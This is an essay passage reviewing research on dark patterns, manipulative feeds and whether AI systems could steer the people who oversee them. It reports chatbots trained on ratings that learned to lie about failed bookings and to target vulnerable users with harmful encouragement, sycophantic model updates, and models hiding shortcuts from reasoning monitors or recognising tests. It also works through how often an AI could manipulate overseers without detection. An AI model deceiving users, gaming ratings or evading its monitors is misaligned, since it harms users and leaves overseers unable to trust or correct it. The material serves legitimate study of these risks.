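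In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users, who couldn't see the failure, tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about the trip. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. The chatbot learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, though the original model had shown almost none in most settings.

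Few real users would reward a therapist for that, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with only a small share of "gameable" users, who would give good ratings to harmful encouragement. When just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

This shows how training on individual conversations can find a way to exploit certain users that an ordinary A/B test would probably miss. Suppose gameable users approve of 90% of harmful replies and 30% of honest ones (invented figures). Exploiting all of them would raise average approval by only 1.2 percentage points, and treating everyone that way would sharply lower ratings. But each conversation has its own text and rating, so the model can learn which kind of reply works with which kind of user.

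The cue was in a short description of the user at the start of each conversation, which for gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. Williams and colleagues report that the exact difference between the descriptions doesn't matter and that the model still found its targets when nothing indicated that they were gullible. A local cue that predicted the rating was enough for the model to select a victim. Its replies drew on much more than the cue, because it had learned from human writing how to sound caring and what a person with an addiction might want to hear.

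The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not done in training. The model almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. It is uncertain whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the reply. If it does, the model had some idea of what was good for people and distorted it to fit whatever had earned approval. In that case, the model is a poor example of steering without any knowledge of values, because it had some and gave harmful advice anyway.

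Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

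The main weakness is that no real people took part. Language models supplied the ratings, and the researchers instructed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The results show what training will do if such users exist, and Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough. They found similar behaviour in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. When they rewarded the model over conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, so the experiment doesn't show long-term planning.

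### From simulated users to real ones

A milder version of the problem reached the public a few months later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, including when they were angry or about to do something impulsive. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

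In small A/B tests before the release, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the test results and released it. The update rewarded a general habit of agreeing, which a model can apply by reading the user's latest message. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Nothing in its account suggests that the model planned to change anyone, and users noticed the flattery within days.

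Competition for an audience can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer to a rival's. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The models wrote for the audience as a whole, not for particular readers. But one of the training methods also taught them to predict what audience members thought of each message, which is richer information than a click.

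Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, respond to a cue as simple as a goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, also from 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied six popular apps. In more than a third of the farewells they analysed, the app tried to keep the user there, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

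An app only needs to recognise the word "goodbye" to do this, though a chatbot that detects that a user is lonely could presumably make a more effective appeal. The study doesn't show where the behaviour came from. A company could have trained its model on how long people stay or instructed the character to be clingy, or the model could have learned the behaviour from fiction about jealous lovers. One of the six apps, which focused on well-being, never used these tactics, so building a companion on a language model doesn't inevitably produce them.

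## Do people notice and resist when they look carefully?

Most people in the experiments on dark patterns and feeds had no particular reason to distrust what they saw. Someone looking for steering might do better, but even a person who sees exactly what a company is doing can still give in when the company makes refusing tedious.

### Spotting dark patterns

In July 2020, Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues showed 406 people in the United Kingdom ten screens adapted from real services (*I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, 2021). They told participants that some of the screens, but not all, contained something that might influence them; nine of the ten did. Participants saw each screen for 10 to 40 seconds, then described what they had noticed and what the company hoped to gain from it.

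Most participants (59%) correctly identified the patterns on at least five of the nine screens, and a quarter did so on seven or more. Some patterns were much easier to identify than others. After explaining each screen, the researchers asked participants to rate how likely it was to influence them and how acceptable it was, on scales from −2 to 2. The table shows six of the nine screens.

| Pattern on the screen | Fully identified it | Likely to influence me | Acceptable |
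|---|---|---|---|
| High demand and limited time | 84% | 0.39 | −0.39 |
| Confirmshaming | 71% | −0.85 | −0.22 |
| Next video plays automatically | 49% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Trick question and preselection | 40% | −0.14 | −0.73 |
| Hidden information and trick question | 16% | 0.36 | −1.17 |
| Several consents in one forced click | 14% | 0.36 | −0.64 |

People easily spotted the message about high demand, which has to be conspicuous to work. They did much worse when the company had hidden something or combined several permissions in one button. Of the nine designs, autoplay got the highest rating for influence but was also the only one people found acceptable on average. Many viewers presumably like it when the next episode starts, so being influenced by a design they recognise isn't always a failure to resist.

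The paper's title comes from a participant who felt manipulated by video streaming and hotel booking sites despite knowing how they worked. But people who identified more patterns thought themselves slightly less likely to be influenced, although a general awareness that designs can influence people made no difference on average. These findings rely on people's predictions about themselves, since nobody had to buy or refuse anything. Someone who says countdown timers would influence them may know themselves better than someone who says they wouldn't.

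Telling people to look for dark patterns seems to help them find them. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues describe a study of mobile apps by Di Geronimo and colleagues, in which most participants failed to recognise dark patterns but improved once they knew some might be present.

Training and extra time don't guarantee that people will notice dark patterns. MohajerAnsari, Aideyan and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces*, asked 26 members of research labs to inspect software copies of the touchscreen systems in Honda, Volvo, GM and Polestar cars. The inspectors had backgrounds in fields such as interface design and privacy, were trained on dark patterns, and had no time limit. Together they documented 65 examples of 17 types, an average of 2.5 per person, but five of them found none. They were unpaid and most looked at only one car, so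 some may not have tried very hard.

The researchers then showed 100 other people short, silent clips of five of these patterns and asked for their impressions. They report a "sophistication paradox", in which subtler patterns raise less suspicion and are therefore harder to resist. The ratings support this only in part. People trusted the manufacturer least after seeing forced consent, where the only button is "Accept", which fits the paradox. But on a seven-point scale from deceptive to honest, they rated a subtler pattern that gets people to share more data than they intend about the same as forced consent (3.4 and about 3.5), and they rated confirmshaming, which is hard to miss, as more honest than either (4.0). People only watched the clips, so the study doesn't show which pattern would have got them to share the most data.

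In a third study, 49 people rated seven clips from cars and seven from online shops, took a brief tutorial on dark patterns and then rated the clips again. At first they rated cars better than shops on ten of eleven scales. After the tutorial, cars kept a significant lead on only one, and their fairness rating had fallen by 1.28 points out of seven. But every clip contained a dark pattern, so we can't tell whether the tutorial taught people to distinguish manipulative screens from honest ones or just made them more suspicious. Participants also had more trouble naming the patterns in the car clips than in the shop clips.

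In the study with 100 participants, 81.6% of those with valid answers said they would read consent screens more carefully in future. Others were resigned, and one wrote "Nothing. It's a car". Refusing is difficult when the screen warns, as one of Honda's did, that switching off data sharing will also disable automatic collision notification. Drivers also can't switch to another car's software as easily as shoppers can leave a website.

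### People with a reason to resist

Opponents of regulation argue that people who care about their privacy can protect it themselves. Matthew Kugler, Lior Strahilevitz, Marshini Chetty and Chirag Mahapatra tested this in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* (2025). They built a convincing imitation of a video streaming service, with real film titles and artwork, and asked American adults to sign up as test users. The study had over 1,500 participants according to the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science, and more than 1,700 according to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*.

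Signing up involved six privacy choices, such as whether to allow cookies or personalised advertisements. Half the participants were told to protect their privacy as much as possible at every step, and the other half were told to choose as they normally would. In each half, some people saw plain screens and others saw dark patterns.

Telling people to maximise their privacy gave them some protection. But obstruction, preselection, confusing wording and making the private option less prominent still got many of them to give up data, even though the researchers found that the group had understood its goal. Nagging alone also increased disclosure. The effects appeared among rich and poor, young and old, and people with all levels of education.

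This is stronger evidence than a high consent rate on an ordinary cookie banner, because the task defines what counts as a mistake. Someone told to protect their privacy who agrees to personalised advertising has failed at the task, whatever they might prefer at home. But the researchers set that standard, and participants lost nothing by failing to meet it. Participants also had a reason to choose carefully but no warning that the site would try to mislead them, and someone who expected tricks might have read the screens differently.

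The experiment also tested a "Do Not Sell" option, based on Californians' right to stop companies from selling or sharing their personal information. A large majority used the option when it was shown plainly, and a substantial minority still used it when dark patterns got in the way. Most people therefore wanted this protection, but whether they got it depended a good deal on how the screen was designed.

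Thinking harder about each choice might help people resist, but the evidence is thin. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021), 228 people in the United Kingdom visited eight invented news sites, supposedly to give their first impressions of the design. Each site opened with a cookie banner that used a different combination of a preselected "Agree", a coloured "Agree" button, and a "Manage options" button in place of a button to refuse. Afterwards, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they had thought about each decision.

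Participants' average rating of their own deliberation was 21. Those who reported more thought were no less affected by the designs, but the designs had no clear effect on anyone. Participants agreed 93.8% of the time, and only 4% of them varied their answer from one site to another, so there was almost no variation in behaviour for deliberation to explain. They also rated their deliberation from memory, on a slider that started at zero.

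Graßl and colleagues then reversed the designs to favour refusal and repeated the experiment with 255 people. Agreement fell to 53.2%. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds that people would refuse, and hiding "Agree" behind "Manage options" multiplied them by about two and a half, while colouring the button had no effect. People misremembered 15.3% of their choices, compared with 2.6% in the first experiment. Some had probably refused without realising it, much as people in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment had unknowingly accepted a subscription. The reversed banners protected people's data, but they relied on the same inattention as the original designs.

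In both experiments, obstruction also made people feel slightly more in control of their data, the opposite of what Graßl and colleagues had expected. A "Manage options" button may make visitors think the company offers a real choice, even when its purpose is to add a step to refusing.

### Warnings during a conversation

Unlike general advice, a warning can arrive at the moment someone needs it. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested such warnings with 150 Americans who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to use a dark pattern in ten of its 28 replies. It might flatter the user, claim to remember the smell of fresh bread, bring up a topic the user hadn't asked about, favour one brand, or encourage something unwise, such as sharing clients' names in a presentation.

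For some participants, a second AI model monitored the conversation. When it detected a dark pattern, an animated dog barked and displayed a question about the reply. One group could dismiss the question, while another had to write an answer before continuing. Two other groups had no live warnings but learned about the five dark patterns beforehand, and one also had to write an example. The researchers recorded how often people followed the chatbot's suggestion after a dark pattern.

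| Group (30 people each) | Followed the suggestion |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% |
| Live warning, can be dismissed | 53.7% |
| Live warning, must write a reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. The clearest example was a choice between two real hotels in Paris. The chatbot praised the one with the worse Google ratings and higher price, and described the other in one plain sentence. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissible warnings. Participants could have looked up the ratings and prices themselves, so the warning may have worked by prompting them to check.

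Participants could also flag any reply they thought contained a dark pattern, and 80% never correctly flagged one. Flattery was especially hard to catch. People flagged it 4% of the time and followed the suggestion that came with it 77% of the time. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate abilities, since the most effective warning didn't lead to more flags. But people whose dog had just barked at a reply had little reason to flag it as well, and people busy planning a trip may not bother to report what they notice.

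The 71.7% doesn't measure how well the dark patterns worked, because no group used a chatbot without them. Many of the suggestions may have been welcome. The monitor also raised about four alarms per person in replies where the researchers hadn't scheduled a dark pattern, so the warnings may have made people more sceptical of everything the chatbot proposed. That would still protect them from bad advice, but they would also reject some good advice.

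Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise other experiments with similar findings. In a shopping task, fewer than one in four people noticed that an AI was steering them towards sponsored products, and a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference to what they chose. In another experiment, people who correctly identified the steering still often picked the promoted option. Training can help people recognise emotional manipulation, but across five studies with 7,286 participants it didn't make them better at telling true claims from false ones unless the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

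### Sending an AI agent instead

People increasingly let AI agents book, buy and cancel things for them. One might expect agents to resist dark patterns easily, because they don't get bored during a long cancellation process or feel embarrassed by confirmshaming, and they have learned from plenty of writing about these tactics.

In *DECEPTICON* (2025), Phil Cuvin, Hao Zhu and Diyi Yang tested AI agents on 700 web tasks, 100 of them from real websites, each containing a dark pattern meant to divert the agent from its instructions. The patterns succeeded in more than 70% of the tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models, and models that spent longer reasoning, were more susceptible. Neither warning the agents in their instructions nor adding a second model as a guard reliably protected them.

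*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), by Jingyu Tang and colleagues, suggests why. They tested agents, people, and people supervising agents on 16 types of dark pattern. The agents often failed to recognise a pattern, and even when they did, they tended to prioritise finishing the task. If an agent's task is to buy a ticket and the site has added insurance to the basket, the agent may treat the insurance as part of the purchase. People fell for the same screens mainly because of habit and mental shortcuts.

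Human supervision helped the agents avoid more dark patterns, but the supervisors found it mentally demanding and tended to focus so narrowly on some parts of the process that they missed others. A supervisor has to follow both the website's behavior and the agent's response. Agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so these failure rates may be out of date. The experiments still show that a dark pattern can work without human impatience or embarrassment, as long as whoever is clicking treats the page as a guide to what to do next.

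### Nine years of Amazon Prime

A consumer who avoids a dark pattern usually protects only themselves. Regulators and courts can compare thousands of complaints, demand internal documents and force a company to change the design for everyone. They have caught much of the steering that individuals miss or put up with, though often years later.

Amazon's process for cancelling its Prime subscription is the best-documented example. Staff called it Iliad, after Homer's epic about a long war, and it was in use by 2017. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, customers had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel. The FTC also accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without their clear consent, for instance through checkout buttons that didn't make it obvious they started a subscription.

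Customers who tried to cancel Amazon Prime were the first to notice how hard it was. In January 2021 the Norwegian Consumer Council, a publicly funded consumer organisation, published a step-by-step account of the process, which it could document without inside information. Consumer groups elsewhere complained to their own authorities, and in 2022 Amazon agreed with the European Commission to let customers in Europe cancel in two clicks. In the United States, the FTC began investigating in March 2021, Amazon simplified the process in April 2023, and the FTC sued that June.

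The complaint drew on internal documents as well as screenshots. Business Insider had already used leaked documents to report in 2022 that cancellations fell by 14% at one point after Iliad began, and that staff had worried for years about customers signing up by accident. The FTC alleged that executives slowed or rejected clearer designs because they would have reduced subscriptions. In one document, an employee called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world".

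Shortly before the trial in September 2025, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting people's payment details before disclosing the subscription terms. The ruling depended on the order in which the screens showed information, so it required no theory of what any customer was thinking. Days after the trial began, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Of that, $1.5 billion was for refunds, and *Regulating Dark Patterns* describes the other $1 billion as the largest civil penalty ever in a case about breaking an FTC rule. According to the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science, Chetty, one of the researchers behind the streaming experiment, also worked on the case.

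At least eight years passed between the introduction of Iliad and the settlement, although the pages were in plain view throughout. Most of the delay came after people had noticed the problem, because the FTC had to gather evidence, overcome the company's resistance and prove that it had broken a particular law.

Sometimes people have little reason to investigate what is on the screen until they see the consequences. The FTC alleged that General Motors used a misleading enrolment process for OnStar that left many drivers unaware that the company was collecting their location and driving behaviour and passing it to consumer reporting agencies. MohajerAnsari and colleagues describe higher insurance premiums and lost coverage among the results. The practice became widely known in March 2024, when *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill wrote about drivers who had found detailed records of their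 trips in files that insurers could buy. The FTC announced its case the following January.

Many dark patterns cost each person too little to justify a lawsuit. Dickinson still prefers private claims under contract and tort law because courts can adapt them to new designs, according to the summary in *Regulating Dark Patterns*. To make such claims worthwhile, Dickinson suggests covering claimants' legal fees or setting fixed damages. Amelia Fletcher and colleagues would instead ban subscriptions that renew unless the customer opts out, which wouldn't depend on anyone noticing the renewal in time.

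### Meta's research on its own users

Outsiders can examine a cancellation process by clicking through it, but they need data or an experiment of their own to see how a feed affects millions of people. Much of what the public knows about Facebook and Instagram comes from Meta's internal research that a whistleblower or a court later made public.

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents, and the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them in September 2021. The documents included a 2019 slide stating that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure came only from girls who already had such issues, and that for most of the problems in the survey, more teenagers said Instagram helped than said it made them worse. The slide reported what girls believed about Instagram's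 effect on them and didn't measure the effect itself.

Court filings that became public in November 2025 described something closer to an experiment. In 2020, in a project called Mercury, Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen to study people who stopped using Facebook for a week. According to the filings, these people reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. Meta ended the project and didn't publish the results. One employee warned that keeping quiet would look like the behaviour of tobacco companies. Meta's spokesman said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed.

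The 2019 slide became public after two years, and the Mercury results after five. Outside researchers had already found small improvements in well-being when they paid people to quit Facebook in a 2018 experiment. The internal documents added evidence of what the company knew and when, which matters a great deal in court.

Neither disclosure shows by itself that the feed was steering people. Someone may feel better after a week without Facebook because they sleep more or see fewer photographs of other people's holidays, regardless of how the posts were ordered. Much of Meta's leaked research is evidence only that a product does harm, not that its ranking system caused the harm.

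### Verdicts on addictive design

Two American juries considered such evidence in March 2026. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million. The state had sued in December 2023 after investigators posing as children set up accounts and recorded what those accounts received. At trial, the state also used internal documents and testimony from former employees.

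The next day, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She argued that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay had made her addicted and worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70%. Both companies disputed the verdict. Her lawyers used the companies' own documents, testimony from executives and experts, and her own life history.

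A verdict of this kind settles whether a company is liable to a particular person under a particular law. It doesn't establish how many other users would have stopped scrolling earlier with a different design, or how much of the effect came from the ranking system and how much from the videos and photographs themselves. The jury only had to decide what was more likely than not. Scientists usually require stronger evidence before they accept that one thing causes another, but a court can't wait years for that evidence.

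The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and the European Commission can demand their risk assessments and internal data without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. In May 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against Meta over matters that included whether the design of Facebook and Instagram encourages addictive behaviour in children. It took until July 2026 to reach a preliminary finding on the two services. Meta can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

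In a similar case, the Commission criticised TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommender in a preliminary finding published in February 2026. It relied on TikTok's risk assessments and internal documents, published research and interviews with addiction experts. Failing to assess and reduce a risk properly can be a violation in itself, so the Commission didn't have to prove that a particular child had become addicted.

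### Rules and ways around them

Each of these cases dealt with a few companies. General rules could work faster, but they are hard to pass and companies adapt to them. The FTC's "Click to Cancel" rule would have required sellers to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2025 because, as *Regulating Dark Patterns* explains, the FTC had not weighed the costs and benefits before issuing it. The FTC can still bring cases one at a time. In one such case, Care.com, a site for finding carers, agreed to pay about $8 million over its cancellation pages and other practices.

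In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. Its earlier consultation covered dark patterns, addictive design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and companies normally get time to comply after that, so the law probably won't protect anyone for some years.

Strahilevitz helped to write California's rules against dark patterns in privacy choices and is now studying their effects with colleagues. According to the University of Chicago Law School, they have found that the rules are working, but that companies are exploiting gaps in them and developing new dark patterns the regulators hadn't anticipated. A/B testing makes this easy even for a company that isn't trying to evade the rules. If the law bans one design, the company can test others, and the one that performs best may also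 confuse people.

### Who did the hiding

In all these cases, people at the companies were responsible for any concealment. The judge in the Amazon case criticised the company for wrongly withholding thousands of documents as confidential legal advice. People at Meta decided not to publish the Mercury results. Staff at X kept the weights in its new ranking formula secret for months.

The interfaces and ranking systems did nothing to hide from investigators. The Norwegian Consumer Council recorded the same lengthy Amazon cancellation process that ordinary customers faced. Feeds don't detect investigators and switch to harmless posts, so accounts posing as children could collect useful evidence. Dark patterns are sometimes designed to escape a user's notice, as when a price appears in small grey print, but anyone with a screenshot and enough time can still find it. Success against these systems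 therefore doesn't show that institutions could catch an AI that recognised its overseers and behaved differently in front of them.

A case against a manipulative design isn't always easy to prove, even when the design is in plain view. Dickinson points out that the complex process of developing an app can produce a manipulative interface that nobody intended. The FTC could quote Amazon's staff, who had discussed in writing what their designs did to customers. But if a company just kept whichever screen won its A/B tests, investigators might find only the totals for each screen.

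## Would the same methods work on people who oversee an AI?

Most customers who tried to cancel Amazon Prime just wanted to finish quickly. People who oversee an AI, including staff who test a model before release, outside evaluators and regulators, are more like the FTC's investigators because part of their job is to look for problems. The argument from dark patterns and feeds holds only if steering works on these people too.

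In a 2019 post, Vendrov and Nixon treat feeds as an early case of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. They believe recommenders have a lot in common with much more capable AI. Both have to withstand people who try to game them, for example, and learn from a limited supply of human judgement. They guessed that aligning the recommenders of the time would solve 1% to 10% of the problem for AI with general human-level abilities, but they could imagine the true figure being 0.1% or 90%.

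The post also blamed feeds for political radicalisation and damaged relationships. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, looked at the four links given as evidence. Two were news articles, one was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one was about the effect of phones on thinking, which might have had nothing to do with recommenders. Shah wasn't convinced either way about whether there was a major problem. In October 2021, Vendrov and Nixon added a correction that called the evidence "quite weak and speculative", but said their main argument didn't depend on it. The experiments on X since then are much better evidence, though the effects they found are small.

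In another exchange under the post, one author argued that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning can carry out complex, novel sequences of actions. A sceptic replied that most such systems are better understood as repeating what worked before. If the sceptic is right, such a system would need many chances to find out what works on overseers before it could steer them.

### How overseers differ from users

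A company needs to test each version of a design on 57,600 people to detect a rise in click rate from 10% to 10.5%. Far fewer people decide whether to trust, correct or shut down an AI. Each may review thousands of outputs, but they remember earlier ones, so a thousand trials on one person provide less information than one trial on each of a thousand people. The small number of overseers protects them from a system that starts with no knowledge of people. It protects them less from a system that has learned from human writing, since chatbots trained on such writing have changed strangers' minds in a single conversation.

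Overseers can also do more than customers can when they catch manipulation. Amazon kept its cancellation process for years after customers began to complain, and a single complaint did it almost no harm. Overseers who catch an AI manipulating people can retrain or withdraw it, as OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o. But they have to act on what they find, and a developer with a launch date to meet has a reason to dismiss a worrying result as a glitch.

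Overseers pay more attention than shoppers, which should help, because people spot more dark patterns once they know some may be present. But people can only check so much. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, says people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer systems and more human labour goes into each deployment. Someone approving an AI agent's two-hundredth request of the day may be no more careful than someone closing a cookie banner. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), developers typically use one AI agent to monitor another. This avoids the problem of human boredom, but AI agents have fallen for dark patterns more often than people did.

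Higher stakes justify slow and expensive checks that nobody would make before buying a food supplement, but they also give some overseers a reason to accept a reassuring answer, because a bad result could cost their employer a great deal of money. People can also care about a decision and still get it wrong, as participants with money at stake did in Bogliacino and colleagues' experiment.

Expertise helps most when the expert knows what a good answer looks like. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o, even though the company's A/B tests hadn't pointed to a problem. But some of the trained inspectors who examined car touchscreens found no dark patterns. The advantage of expertise will also shrink as AI systems come to know more than the experts who check them.

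Shared records help overseers because they can compare thousands of cases, while each customer sees only their own screen. If a system tries two approaches on people and the difference in results is large enough for the system to learn from, that difference is also in the logs. An auditor who knows which two approaches to compare can find it with as many records as the system needed. Testing 1,000 possible comparisons requires a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, but this only about triples the number of records required. The advantage disappears if the logs don't record what the system varied, or if nobody thinks of the right comparison.

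Finally, overseers can change the system. A user can mute an account or leave the app, but X's staff can change the weight on replies for everyone. This is probably the biggest difference, but it may not last. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined a world that has delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would have no alternative workforce, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the delegation.

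### What one detection does to an experiment

Suppose that a system knows nothing about its overseers and tries to learn how to steer them through an ordinary A/B test. With 57,600 trials per version, it needs 115,200 in total. Suppose also that overseers notice each trial with probability q, independently of the others, and that one detection ends the experiment. The chance of finishing is

(1 − q)<sup>115,200</sup> ≈ e<sup>−115,200q</sup>

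If overseers notice one trial in 100,000 (q = 0.00001), the system has about a 32% chance of finishing a test. If they notice one in 10,000 (q = 0.0001), the chance is about 0.001%. A single test gives the system at most a small improvement, and even at the lower detection rate, its chance of finishing ten tests in a row is about 0.001%.

Larger effects take fewer trials to find. The mild dark patterns in Luguri and Strahilevitz's first study raised acceptance by 14.5 percentage points, which a test with about 110 people per version could detect. If overseers noticed one trial in a hundred, a system would have about an 11% chance of finishing that test unnoticed. But effects this large are rare among designs chosen without considering how people will react. Luguri and Strahilevitz already knew which screens were likely to work, and a system that knew as much about its overseers wouldn't be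 relying on trial and error alone.

Trial and error on live overseers is a poor way to learn how to steer them, even if they aren't especially alert. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, people planning a trip flagged the chatbot's flattery only 4% of the time. At that rate, an experiment that ended at the first flag would last 25 attempts on average.

The calculation assumes that one detection is enough to stop the AI, but how overseers respond to a warning can matter as much as how often they notice something. The automated monitor in the same experiment often flagged replies with no planned dark pattern. An institution could hardly use an AI that it shut down at every alarm, so it would probably wait for a clear case or several unclear ones. If overseers notice one trial in 10,000 but act only on the tenth detection, the chance of finishing the 115,200 trials rises from 0.001% to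 about 29%.

### Are people gullible?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier would expect overseers to notice many attempts to steer them. In *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, a summary of the book *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier argues that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by religious leaders, politicians or advertisers. Through what Mercier calls "open vigilance", people check whether a message fits what they already believe and whether the arguments for it are good. They also consider whether the speaker is well informed, has their interests at heart and will answer for mistakes.

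The theory behind this appears in *Epistemic Vigilance*, by Sperber, Clément, Mercier and colleagues. Humans depend on what others tell them, which exposes them to errors and lies. The theory holds that people have mental mechanisms for protecting themselves, because communication could not stay worthwhile without some protection. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are more discriminating than their reputation suggests, but does not accept that deception is therefore rare or usually fails.

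Several experiments on feeds and persuasion support Mercier. Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram did not significantly change users' attitudes, and most of the effect AI persuaders had on people's views in a conversation had faded months later. But the persuaders did change people's minds at first, and people's vigilance did little to help them tell true claims from false ones.

This kind of vigilance also works only when there is a claim to evaluate. A ticked box contains no claim that anyone could doubt, and a feed doesn't show which posts it leaves out. People who agreed not to decline the data protection plan had misread a question rather than believed a bad argument. If Mercier is right, vigilance therefore protects overseers more from what an AI tells them than from how it selects and arranges what they see. An overseer who reads an AI's summary of 10,000 records can question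 every sentence in it and still not know what the AI left out.

### Training supplies the trials

The detection calculation applies to a system that experiments on overseers while in use. A system gets far more chances during training, when developers have it attempt a huge number of tasks, score the attempts and adjust the system towards whatever scored well. If someone notices a manipulative answer, that answer gets a low score and the run continues.

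This greatly changes how vigilant people have to be. Suppose that a trick adds *g* to the score if nobody notices it and subtracts *c* if somebody does. On average it raises the score when (1 − q)*g* is greater than q*c*, that is, when

q < *g* / (*g* + *c*)

If the penalty is nine times the gain, the trick yields a net gain on average whenever overseers notice it less than 10% of the time. The live experiment had only a 32% chance of finishing undetected if overseers noticed one trial in 100,000. But in training, a system can be caught thousands of times and still learn the trick. This can happen without anyone intending it, as it did with the models that learned to exploit simulated users for better ratings.

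A large enough penalty, applied often enough, makes a trick not worth using. But the penalty falls on what the checker notices, which may not be quite what the developer wants to stop. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run where pressure on a model's written reasoning made it discuss its shortcuts less openly but did not make the shortcuts less frequent.

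In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods of training AI on human feedback, bases a broader warning on the gap between what people can measure and what they want. He argues that machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. In the discussion under the post, he imagines an AI trained to take actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. He thinks it would probably avoid killing anyone, because that would look terrible on video. But if things went wrong in a way too complicated for people to follow, the videos would still look fine.

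In this example, the rating has the same role as a click in a feed. Developers can record and optimise this reaction, so they use it in place of something they can't. Overseers look harder than hurried shoppers do, but however careful, honest and motivated the raters are, it won't help much if the video doesn't contain what they need to know.

When he wrote this, Christiano thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even if they didn't, he expected them to prevent the most obvious failures, such as an AI tampering with the cameras, for a long time. An AI learning to do that would usually make clumsy attempts first, and a weaker AI could recognise these and give them a low reward. He expected this protection to break down eventually, but late.

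Carl Shulman, replying to Christiano, doubted that the world would stay halfway between success and failure for long. He argued that if people had reasonably well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo much of the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on Facebook. If they had already lost the power to undo such things, they would go on to lose control almost completely. The disagreement is partly about timing, because noticing a problem helps only if people can still change the system. Christiano's point about complexity suggests that some problems may become visible only after people have lost that ability.

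### What a steerer must know about objections

To steer people who might object, a system needs some information about their objections. How much it needs to know about their values depends on whether it has to predict what will make them check, what they will conclude, or why they care.

A program could learn from a company's past expense claims that reviewers usually double-check dinners over £100. This prediction has the same form as a click prediction, P(check | *x*, *a*), where *x* is the reviewer's record and *a* is the claim. It requires almost no information about what the reviewer values, and none about why expensive dinners are a concern.

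Unlike feeds, recent AI models often recognise tests, which gives them some information about when people are checking. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

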